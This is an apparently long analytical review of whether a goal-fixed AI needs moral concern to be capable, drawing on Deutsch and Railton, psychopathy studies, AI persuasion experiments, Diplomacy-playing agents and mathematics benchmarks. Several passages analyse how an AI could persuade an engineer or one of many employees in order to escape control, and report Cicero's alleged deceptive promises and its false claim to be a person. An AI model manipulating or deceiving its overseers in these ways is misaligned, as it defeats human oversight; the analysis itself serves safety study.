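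An AI could think research was worthwhile without foreseeing the use of a particular discovery. If one in every 1,000 investigations of poorly understood substances has led to something worth 100,000 units, such an investigation is worth 100 units on average, and the factory program should be willing to spend 50 on one without knowing what it might find. Jeffrey finds similar reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates says that people will be better off if they believe they ought to inquire into what they don't know. If knowledge is worth 1,000 units and wasted effort loses 1, inquiry is worthwhile on average even if the chance of success is 1 in 1,000.

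Such estimates would be very rough. People remember the obscure research that led to nuclear power and forget most of the research that led nowhere, so the AI could easily overestimate the success rate. It would also have to guess which of many unexplained phenomena to study. Human funding agencies have the same difficulty, and they cannot identify the next uranium by questioning their goals. A scientist who finds something fascinating may study it for years with no prospect of a reward, which could be an advantage. Developers could build curiosity into an AI too, and it could be curious about uranium without asking whether its goals are good.

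### Deutsch's argument from criticism

Deutsch makes a stronger claim, that an agent creates new explanations only if it is free to criticise all its ideas, including its goals. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all new knowledge comes from guessing and then criticising the guesses. Adjusting the probabilities of existing hypotheses is not enough, because it never produces a new one. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

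1. Nobody can know in advance which ideas a new explanation will require.
2. A program that cannot consider some ideas will therefore eventually meet a problem it cannot solve.
3. Goals are ideas like any others, and a thinker creates and improves them as it searches for understanding.
4. So a program that is unable to criticise and change its goals will not be able to keep creating explanations.

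Deutsch says chess programs have improved because programmers have confined them ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. A general intelligence could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose not to, or play the most interesting continuation, or invent a new game. A writer whom Häggström quoted on his blog in 2022 drew on Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* to argue that no one can limit a universal mind without giving up nearly all of its abilities.

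This goes further than the charge that it would be arbitrary for an AI to question everything except its goal, because it explains why such an AI would be weak. It would be unable to invent anything fundamentally new, and it would fail when people did something it had not foreseen. Deutsch says that confining a person's creativity to a single obsession makes them worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

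Deutsch's evidence comes from human prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years, people had brains capable of innovation but hardly innovated. He thinks their cultures suppressed new ideas so effectively that most people could not imagine doing anything differently. This explanation is speculative, and even if it is right, it supports the argument only weakly. These cultures suppressed novelty of every kind, including new tools, whereas a purely instrumental AI would be free to invent any tool. A better comparison would be a society that rewarded every discovery that served one unquestioned purpose.

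The physicists who built the atomic bomb come closer. They created a great deal of new knowledge for a purpose the government had set. But they could question that purpose, and Joseph Rotblat left the project when he concluded that Germany would not build a bomb. So this example does not show that people unable to question their purpose would have succeeded.

### Open knowledge and fixed goals

In their dialogue, the psychologist Steven Pinker told Deutsch that he could see why a creative system's knowledge would have to be unlimited, but not why its goals would. Someone could ask it for a new melody or a new cure, he said, without giving it any desire for freedom. Deutsch replied that a system looking for a way to generate electricity in 1900 would have to choose between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy. To choose, it would need values it could change, or it would eventually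 run out of things to try.

The values in this example rank subgoals. A system that wanted only electricity could give up on steam and turn to uranium because it expected uranium to produce more electricity. It could also change how it judges whether a theory is promising if its old way had led to too many failures. The best reply to Deutsch is therefore that a system can be open to any idea and still have a fixed standard for deciding what to do with it. In the third step of his argument, Deutsch assumes that a final goal is one of the guesses a thinker makes in trying to understand the world. But a goal that designers build into the part of the system that chooses actions isn't a guess, and a better explanation of the world would not refute it.

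Natural selection offers a partial comparison. It has produced eyes, wings and immune systems by preserving variations that helped organisms reproduce, without any judgment about whether reproduction is worthwhile. Deutsch could fairly respond that natural selection does not understand anything. Nobody could have gone from discovering radioactivity to building a reactor by trial and error alone.

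Deutsch's argument is more convincing as a claim about what designers can guarantee. He says that nobody could prove from a thinking program's initial state which thoughts it would never have. In basic research, decades can pass before a discovery proves useful, so an AI could rarely use its final goal to judge whether it was on the right track. It would have to judge its ideas mostly by other standards, such as whether they explained something puzzling, and it would keep revising those standards. Like other shortcuts, these standards could become final goals, though that might not make the AI any safer. Deutsch himself says that artificial general intelligences could be as dangerous as humans, and he told Pinker that the most plausible route to an AI catastrophe would be a revolt by AIs that people had enslaved.

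The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch about a future system that solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity, and explains why it chose that problem. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. But this test would not settle his disagreement with Pinker. Deutsch could say that the system must have chosen its own motivation, while Pinker could say that it chose the problem to serve a goal its developers gave it.

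To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know the system's final goal from something other than its discoveries, such as how its developers built and trained it. They could then let it choose its own problems in a field where nobody knew which ideas would be useful. If it kept producing new explanations for years and using them to serve the original goal, that would be strong evidence against Deutsch's argument. The argument would be much stronger if every method developers tried for keeping a system's goal fixed also stopped it from making discoveries, while otherwise similar systems that could revise their goals kept making them.

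## What psychopathy shows about skill without moral concern

A callous but skilled manipulator would show that understanding people doesn't require caring about them. Psychologists have tested this mainly in people with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include callousness, little remorse, superficial charm, impulsiveness and poor control of behaviour. Dung suggests that psychopaths might be real amoralists, people who understand morality but are unmoved by it.

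The usual measure of psychopathy is the psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. Richell, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) explain in *Theory of mind and psychopathy* that an assessor reads a person's file, interviews him if possible, and scores him from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items. They counted men who scored 30 or more as psychopathic.

*Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) describes the two groups of traits that the checklist covers. Factor 1 consists of emotional and interpersonal traits, such as callousness, and Factor 2 of antisocial, impulsive and disorganised behaviour. Only some of the Factor 1 traits resemble a lack of moral concern. In principle, a man could score zero on the two items about remorse and empathy and still reach 36 points, so a high total is an imperfect sign that someone doesn't care about others.

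### Reading other people

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think, want and feel "theory of mind". In 1996, Blair and colleagues asked offenders to infer the thoughts, feelings and intentions of characters in short stories. Psychopathic offenders did about as well as non-psychopathic offenders, but the stories may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

Richell and colleagues used a harder test, in which prisoners looked at photographs of people's eyes and chose the word, such as "bored" or "dispirited", that best described each person's state of mind. From a pool of 200 men, they selected 19 who were psychopathic and 18 who scored 20 or less on the checklist. The psychopathic men averaged 23.9 correct answers out of 36 and the others averaged 26.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that psychopathic people have no general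 impairment in theory of mind.

That conclusion was too strong for such a small study. If psychopathic men in general did worse by this much, a study of 37 people would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in three.

Larger reviews have had different results. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits tended to do worse on theory of mind tasks. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* reports that two meta-analyses found deficits in both understanding and sharing feelings, with a slightly larger deficit in sharing them. These findings contradict the common view that psychopathic people understand feelings normally but do not share them.

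By contrast, a 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, which Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises, found little evidence that people who score high on Hare's checklists lack empathy of either kind. The review covered 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people whom researchers had assessed with the checklists. Only 182 of the 1,672 results, about 11 percent, were statistically significant.

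Counting results in this way can hide a real difference, because small studies often miss one. If that had happened here, studies with a better chance of detecting a difference should have produced more significant results, but they produced fewer. Larsen and colleagues could not estimate the size of any difference because the studies reported their results too inconsistently to combine.

If this review is right, many psychopathic prisoners have ordinary empathy, so their skill at reading people does not show whether an agent could have that skill without concern. If Song and colleagues are right, more callous people may understand others less well on average, but that does not show that understanding requires concern. In Richell and colleagues' study, nine of the 19 psychopathic men named feelings from photographs at least as well as the average member of the general public. If even one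 of them cared nothing for other people, this skill does not require concern. But the test did not establish that any of them was so indifferent, and Larsen and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether it is a valid measure. The task is also far easier than deceiving a suspicious person for weeks.

Other experiments suggest that psychopathic people can understand others when they try, but often don't try. According to *Thinking about Others' Minds*, Drayton and colleagues (2018) found that psychopathic adults could deliberately take another person's perspective but did not always do so spontaneously. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a brain-scanning study by Meffert and colleagues in which participants watched films of hands being hurt. When psychopathic adults simply watched, their brain activity resembled their response to their own pain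 less closely than it did in other people. The difference disappeared when the researchers told them to imagine what the person in the film felt. The review calls the interpretation of these results somewhat speculative because it rests on brain activity alone.

A purely instrumental AI might be similarly selective, attending to people's feelings only when that served its goal. Someone who takes another person's perspective only when it seems useful may not notice when a victim becomes suspicious. An AI could avoid this mistake by constantly monitoring people's reactions, which would require attention and computing power but not sympathy.

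### Telling right from wrong

Most people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that children as young as three will accept talking in class if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting someone is wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair tested a small number of psychopathic offenders and found that they did not reliably make this distinction. Surprisingly, they tended to treat all the acts as moral wrongs, saying that breaches of convention were unacceptable even if someone in authority allowed them.

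One explanation is that people who do not feel for victims cannot see why hurting someone differs from breaking a rule. Another is that the prisoners condemned everything because they wanted to make a good impression.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to rule out the second explanation with a forced-choice version of the test that was harder to answer strategically. Among 109 imprisoned offenders, the total psychopathy score did not predict how well people distinguished the two kinds of wrong. IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

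Levy points out that one of those narrower groups, the emotional traits, was associated with worse performance. These traits are the closest to a lack of concern, so the result for the total score does not show that concern makes no difference. A person could also do well on the test by knowing how other people classify the acts, even if he sees nothing wrong with them himself.

Research on people outside prison suggests that what someone judges acceptable can differ from what they would do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes an experiment in which 102 students considered dilemmas such as whether to harm one person to save several. Those with stronger psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say they would cause the harm, but no more likely to say it was acceptable.

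Other studies find differences in judgment. *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses an online study that asked some participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits affected both people's own standards and their understanding of society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affected judgments about frightening people, which standard dilemmas about killing do not test. Some of these differences might matter in practice, because a manipulator who misjudged how people react to threats could make serious mistakes.

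In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris concludes that attempts to show that psychopaths cannot make moral judgments have largely failed. This fits Dung's claim that an agent can understand morality without being moved by it, but these experiments are weak evidence that such understanding can exist with no moral motivation at all.

### Railton's hypothesis

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Railton hypothesizes that ethical learning and other learning depend on each other. If so, a lack of concern might damage a callous person's other abilities, even if they can understand others and know what others consider wrong.

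His argument starts with infants. A baby who refused to rely on her senses until she had proof they were reliable would never learn anything, because she could get that proof only by using them. She also has to trust people before she can find out whom to trust. Other people affect her more than anything else around her, so she learns to predict them by representing their goals and beliefs, including ones that differ from her own.

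Railton argues that these representations also let her recognise harm and unfairness from somebody else's point of view. By age three or four, children across a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. He also points out that people solve most difficult problems by sharing information and work, which requires trust and a willingness to cooperate.

This account explains well how one learning process could produce both practical and ethical abilities, but it does not show that an agent needs both. An AI needs an accurate model of a child to predict the child's distress, and to act ethically it must also give that distress some weight in its decisions. Railton recognises this second step when he says that an AI could simulate others without sharing their experiences if it learned to model their internal states and gave their goals "intrinsic weight". An AI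 that only wanted to predict or control people could model their internal states without giving their goals intrinsic weight.

Railton thinks psychopathy is suggestive evidence for his hypothesis. He cites research that found psychopathic people have serious problems paying attention, controlling impulses, and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves as well as others. These problems make it hard for them to stick to long-term goals and plans. He also cites Olderbak and colleagues (2018), who reported that psychopathic men had lower general mental ability but no deficit in perceiving emotions.

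### Planning, impulses and punishment

*Executive Functions in Psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024) provides a better test because it separates the callous traits from the impulsive ones. It combines 50 studies with 5,694 participants to examine executive functions, the mental abilities people use to control their behaviour. Psychopathy was associated with small deficits in planning and in holding back impulses, but these were specific to the antisocial and impulsive traits. People with stronger interpersonal and emotional psychopathic traits showed no deficit and did better on some measures.

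These results count against Railton's use of psychopathy. If a lack of concern damaged planning, the emotional traits should have been linked to deficits. But the traits that were not linked to deficits included boldness as well as callousness. Boldness might improve performance, for instance by keeping people calm during a test, and this could hide some harm that callousness does to planning. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare people who differ in callousness but are equally bold and impulsive.

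Trouble learning from punishment may be a better example of the kind of link Railton has in mind. Kozhuharova and colleagues describe a classic study in which David Lykken found that psychopathic people reacted less to a signal that predicted an electric shock and were worse at learning to avoid responses that brought punishment. Many researchers have attributed this to a lack of fear.

Someone who feels little fear might fail to learn from a scolding for hitting another child, and later fail to learn from losing money on a bad investment. His lack of fear would then have made him both less moral and less prudent, but his lack of concern for others would not have caused his imprudence. An AI would not need to feel fear to avoid repeating mistakes. For example, a factory program could record that a machine broke at high speed, lower its estimate of the output at that speed, and choose a slower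 speed next time.

Railton accepts that people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who manipulate others for their own advantage, can be quite intelligent and achieve considerable long-term success. He argues that they succeed by exploiting communities that more cooperative people have built. They are more likely to choose the "economically rational" strategy in trust games, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. A player who does not expect to meet the other again keeps the most money by giving nothing back. Railton says that no known human community mainly behaves this way, and that the communities that work together most effectively depart from it most.

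If he is right, a society of Machiavellians would be less inventive than ours. But an AI trying to overpower humanity could use the science, software and markets that already exist instead of building a society from nothing. If it needed collaborators, it might run copies of itself that shared its final goal. In Railton's example, self-driving cars learn faster if they share data than if each withholds its data for a strategic advantage. Cars that all served one owner's goal would have a reason to share data even if none gave any weight to the interests of others.

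### People outside prison and machines

Prison samples can make callous people look less competent than they are, because those who plan well and control their impulses are more likely to stay out of prison. Studies of the general public partly correct for this. *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey in which Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards asked 300 students and other adults about their personalities and empathy. Callous people reported sharing others' feelings less and being less concerned about them. Antisocial people reported more difficulty understanding others' perspectives. Self-centred people reported less concern but a relatively intact understanding of others.

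This is roughly the separation between understanding and concern that an instrumental AI would need. But the survey relied on self-reports, and someone who thinks he understands others may be wrong. Empathy scores explained 58 percent of the variation in callousness. Part of this could come from overlap between the questionnaires, since someone who says others' suffering doesn't bother him is likely to score as both callous and unsympathetic.

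None of these studies tested whether people could evaluate their own goals. A callous man might decide that making money is not worth a lifetime of work and take up fishing instead, without becoming any kinder. If he were also a brilliant strategist, he would show that strategy does not require moral concern, but Müller and Cannon could still say that it requires the ability to question goals, which he has. Psychopathy is also a poor model of an AI with a fixed goal, such as a paperclip maximiser, because many psychopathic people have trouble sticking to any long-term goal.

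Psychopathy is also limited evidence about machines because machines learn differently from the way humans develop. Richell and colleagues suggested that psychopathic people might read others' minds using different brain regions from most people, regions that had compensated for early emotional deficits during development. If humans can develop this skill in two ways, a machine might acquire it in another way.

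Railton can reply that parts of his argument don't depend on human biology. Any agents who can rely on each other can gain from trust and cooperation. But an AI that learns from human writing gets much of this benefit without earning anyone's trust, because people have already cooperated to produce the knowledge. An AI that learned mainly by working with people who could refuse to deal with it would be more like Railton's infant. It would have to learn how to keep their cooperation, though it might do so without coming to care about them.

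## Experiments on AI persuasion and social reasoning

Studies of psychopathy can only show what a human mind does with little concern for others. Researchers can test machines directly, and since 2025 they have run large experiments on AI's ability to change people's minds, a skill it would probably need to escape human control.

### Contests between AI and human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several groups of human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

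The human persuaders were debaters and canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

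| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

To try to close the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues brought 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by 1 point, which could easily be chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, 95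 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). At human speed, then, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and its lead came from how much it could write.

Much of what the AI wrote was factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The link between claims and persuasiveness is a correlation between group averages, so it is weaker evidence than the slowing experiment, which directly changed the AI's pace and length.

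In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When 2,782 people rated the policies again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. To shift public opinion permanently, an AI would presumably have to keep talking to people, and nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. But a brief change of mind would be enough if an AI needed a guard to connect it to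 the internet.

### Where the persuasiveness comes from

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes language models persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

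Two strategies that rely more on the listener's own outlook, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing is a patient, non-judgemental exchange about personal experiences. Giving the model information about the listener, such as her initial opinion and reasons for it, added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than 1 point.

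These results suggest that the models succeeded mostly by supplying facts, which listeners weighed by their own values, rather than through unusual insight into individuals. By contrast, the fraudster who pretended to be Carol had to judge which of her loyalties Ruth would act on. The models still needed some sense of what people care about, because an argument for a higher minimum wage, for example, has to mention things like rent and food. But this is much less understanding than philosophers have in mind when they ask whether understanding a value requires sharing it.

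The 2025 experiments also included a simple case of instrumental competence. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would shift the person's opinion most. The researchers had chosen the position to argue for in advance, and no step assessed whether it deserved support. The method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two models that anyone can download, and made the smaller one roughly as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models. Training models to imitate successful earlier conversations had no significant effect.

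When these methods and instructions made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. A persuader that cared about accuracy for its own sake might have refused to trade accuracy for persuasiveness, but a purely instrumental one would make that trade unless it expected people to find out.

Persuasiveness depended less on general ability than one might expect. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. This mildly supports the view that skill at persuasion can grow without other abilities.

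The link between information and persuasion appeared in both projects, with partly different models, but the same researcher led both, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, which is consistent with the larger decline that the later project found after five to ten months. AI's advantage over people in persuasion is fairly new. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which found that AI was on average no more persuasive than people.

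### From a listener to an institution

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, were paid for their time and lost nothing by changing their minds. An engineer in charge of an off switch might lose her job if an AI persuaded her, and she would have rules to follow and colleagues to consult. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI may also be unable to reach the people it would try to persuade. They add that all the persuaders in their experiments were writing to strangers, and that the largest sum at stake in the giving experiment was £1.

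Institutions can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to agree. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. Suppose that an AI needs the consent of five officials and has a 48 percent chance of persuading each, independently of the others. It would persuade all five only about 2.5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.24 percent for a human with a 30 percent chance of persuading each official.

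An institution that any one employee can compromise is much weaker. If an AI can approach 100 employees and has a 1 percent chance of persuading each, it has a 63 percent chance of persuading at least one, unless somebody reports the attempt first. Real officials also influence each other, so one sceptic might warn the rest, or one convert might persuade them. None of the persuasion experiments tested a group that knew an AI was trying to manipulate it and had procedures for resisting.

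### Tests of reasoning about beliefs

Persuasion experiments measure whether people change their minds, which doesn't reveal how a model represents those people's minds. Theory of mind tests try to measure that representation more directly. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket requires distinguishing where the marble is from where Sally believes it is.

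Researchers disagree about what it means when a language model passes a theory-of-mind test, and *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) cites papers on both sides. One title says that language models achieve adult human performance on higher-order tasks, which involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. Another says that they fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks, and a third calls the tests "broken" for language models.

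If the story is altered so that Sally watches through a window while Anne moves the marble, Sally will look in the box. A model that still answers "the basket" has probably matched the story to the many copies of the original in its training text. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 showed human-like patterns on many such tasks but was far from consistent. That result is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now, though they may also have been trained on more of the published tests.

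Several papers criticize models that pass such tests by comparing them to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He stopped tapping his hoof when the questioner's posture changed at the right number. Hans was very good at reading people, even though he had no idea what they were thinking about. A manipulator could achieve a lot with cues like these, but it would struggle when they stopped working, as when Ruth unexpectedly wanted to tell Carol's daughter about the loan.

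Newer tests therefore require models to use beliefs, not only answer questions about them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) assesses whether language models can plan and act to make others believe something. In Sally's case, this might mean moving the marble so that she looks in the wrong place. That is closer to what a manipulator does, but even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model could question its own goal, because deceiving Sally doesn't require that.

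### What the Diplomacy programs were missing

The board game Diplomacy offers better evidence about whether an agent needs to share people's ends, because researchers have built programs for it with and without knowledge of human players. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. They need allies to make progress, but only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

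Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by having it play against itself, without any data from human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, taking 87 percent of the points over 26 games. In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human play. DORA averaged 11 percent of the points, less than the 14.3 percent expected if all seven were equally good. But a single SearchBot among six DORAs got only 1.1 percent.

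DORA was playing well by conventions that nobody else used. When two allies attack a province together, one has to support the exact move that the other makes, so they need the same expectations about who will attack and where. If the supporting ally expects a different attack, the support fails, even if that attack would have been a good one.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, repaired this by adding a model of human play. They first trained a program to imitate people. Their new agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play much as DORA had, but each simulated player maximised

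expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

where π is the player's strategy, τ is the imitation of human play, and D measures how far they differ. If λ is large, the player behaves like a typical human. If it is close to zero, the player simply tries to score as much as possible.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, averaging 27 and 26 percent of the points. DORA ranked 32nd and averaged 13 percent. Because the margins of error were wide, the researchers did not claim that Diplodocus had beaten the best humans, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is hard to explain as luck.

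The formula's reward for playing as people do hardly gave Diplodocus a human value, because the agent barely applied that reward to its own moves. After the first turn it chose its moves with a λ of 0.0001, while it planned as if other players' λ could be as high as 0.1. It used the human model mainly to predict what others would do. Another program in the tournament, BRBot, had trained against imitations of people with no reward for playing like them. It averaged 23 percent, well ahead of DORA, so most of the gain seems to have come from information about people.

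DORA also had the same goal as the other players, since everyone in the game wants supply centres. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA in the same way from a different random start, but the two agents still could not work together. Each did badly among six copies of the other, scoring 7.5 and 3.2 percent.

The cooking game Overcooked separates goals from information even more clearly, because partners share a single score. According to *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they did much worse than agents designed to work with that model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

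Human data may not always be necessary. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) reports that agents trained with varied artificial partners cooperated better with people than agents trained with imitations of people did. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents in the original game failed with new partners largely because they met situations they had never seen in training, and concluded that the game is a poor test of coordination. All of these explanations concern the agents' experience, and none requires an agent to adopt a human partner's values or question its own goal.

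These games leave an important gap in the evidence, however, because their rules give every player a goal that the others can recognise. An AI with a bizarre goal in the real world would have to predict people who did not expect anyone to have such a goal. Records of human moves also reflect human values, such as gratitude towards an ally or a grudge against a traitor. Although Diplodocus did not have to resent anyone to learn that people retaliate, it learned this from the moves of people who felt resentment.

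Cicero, released in 2022, added conversation. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues took a language model trained on internet text and trained it further on messages from human games. A separate planner used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do, then chose Cicero's moves. The language model wrote messages to suit that plan. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once.

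Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, found that Cicero won mostly through strategy rather than persuasion. It won 20 of the 24 games they arranged with people. But when it suggested a move that a human player had not planned, the player adopted it only 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent for suggestions from other humans. The players knew that some of their opponents were programs and usually worked out which, which may have made them less willing to listen. In games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication gained a copy only 0.2 supply centres on average, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. These results suggest that an AI may be able to defeat people in a social contest without being especially persuasive.

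Researchers disagree about how honest Cicero was. *AI Deception* (2023) accuses it of making promises it never intended to keep, and describes how it gave a false excuse after a ten-minute breakdown, pretending to be a person with a girlfriend. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in 0.76 percent of its messages to humans, half the rate in messages between humans, but about half of the cases their method flagged were false positives.

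Later work uses general-purpose language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents a way to test any of them on full games of Diplomacy, including negotiation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) mentions earlier research in which changing the prompt switched models from cooperative to adversarial negotiation without retraining. That suggests the same learned skill can serve different aims, at least when a person supplies the aim.

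### The values in the training text

Every system in these experiments that talked to people had first learned from human writing, which is the main limit on what the experiments can show. Human writing is full of evaluation, from restaurant reviews to court judgments and apologies. A model that argues well for lower rents has learned from people who cared about rents. Nobody has tested persuasion by a system with no evaluative capacity, so the model's success cannot show what such a system could do.

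Müller and Cannon could say that language models persuade people because they have absorbed the human ability to weigh ends. Their critics could say that the models have absorbed only information about how people weigh ends. Both explanations predict that the models will be persuasive. DORA comes closest to an agent that has absorbed neither, and it played superbly against one opponent but was mediocre against several. But it played a board game in which the players exchanged no messages, and the later programs suggest that it lacked information about people.

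If developers removed all evaluation from the training text, they would also remove most of its information about people. So if the resulting model failed to persuade anyone, that would not settle the question.

A better experiment would give every agent the same information and vary what the agent does with it, as the Diplodocus researchers partly did. Every agent would use the same frozen model, trained on human text, only to predict how people will react. A separate planner that had never seen human text would make the agent's decisions. One planner would have a goal, such as getting a file out of a company, that no forecast of people's moral reasoning could change. A second would have the same goal but also give some weight to the interests of the people it dealt with. A third could give up the goal if it conflicted with other standards. To make the test fair, researchers would score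 the third planner only on runs in which it kept the goal.

The company could consist of volunteers who know that an AI will try to manipulate them, can consult each other and earn more if the file stays where it is. If the planner with the fixed goal did as well as the others, even in situations unlike its training, information about people would be enough for this kind of manipulation. If it kept falling behind as the situations became stranger, even though all three had the same predictions, that would be real evidence for Müller and Cannon's view.

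## Trials of AI systems doing research

Researchers choose a problem, try to solve it, and judge whether the result is any good. AI systems have become very good at solving problems people set them. There is much less evidence that they can choose their own problems or judge their own results, the parts of research that seem to need the most evaluative judgment.

### Solving problems that people set

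The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied and were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked these from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. According to the benchmark's web page (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026), each had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

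Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. It had no internet access, but it could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

The low scores partly reflect the rules. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved three more problems in extra attempts with larger budgets, with each solution costing more than $300. But the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and Astra failed several times on most of the remaining problems. Writing a proof in Lean can also be much harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős conjecture earlier in 2026, its proof was 18 pages long, and the later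 Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

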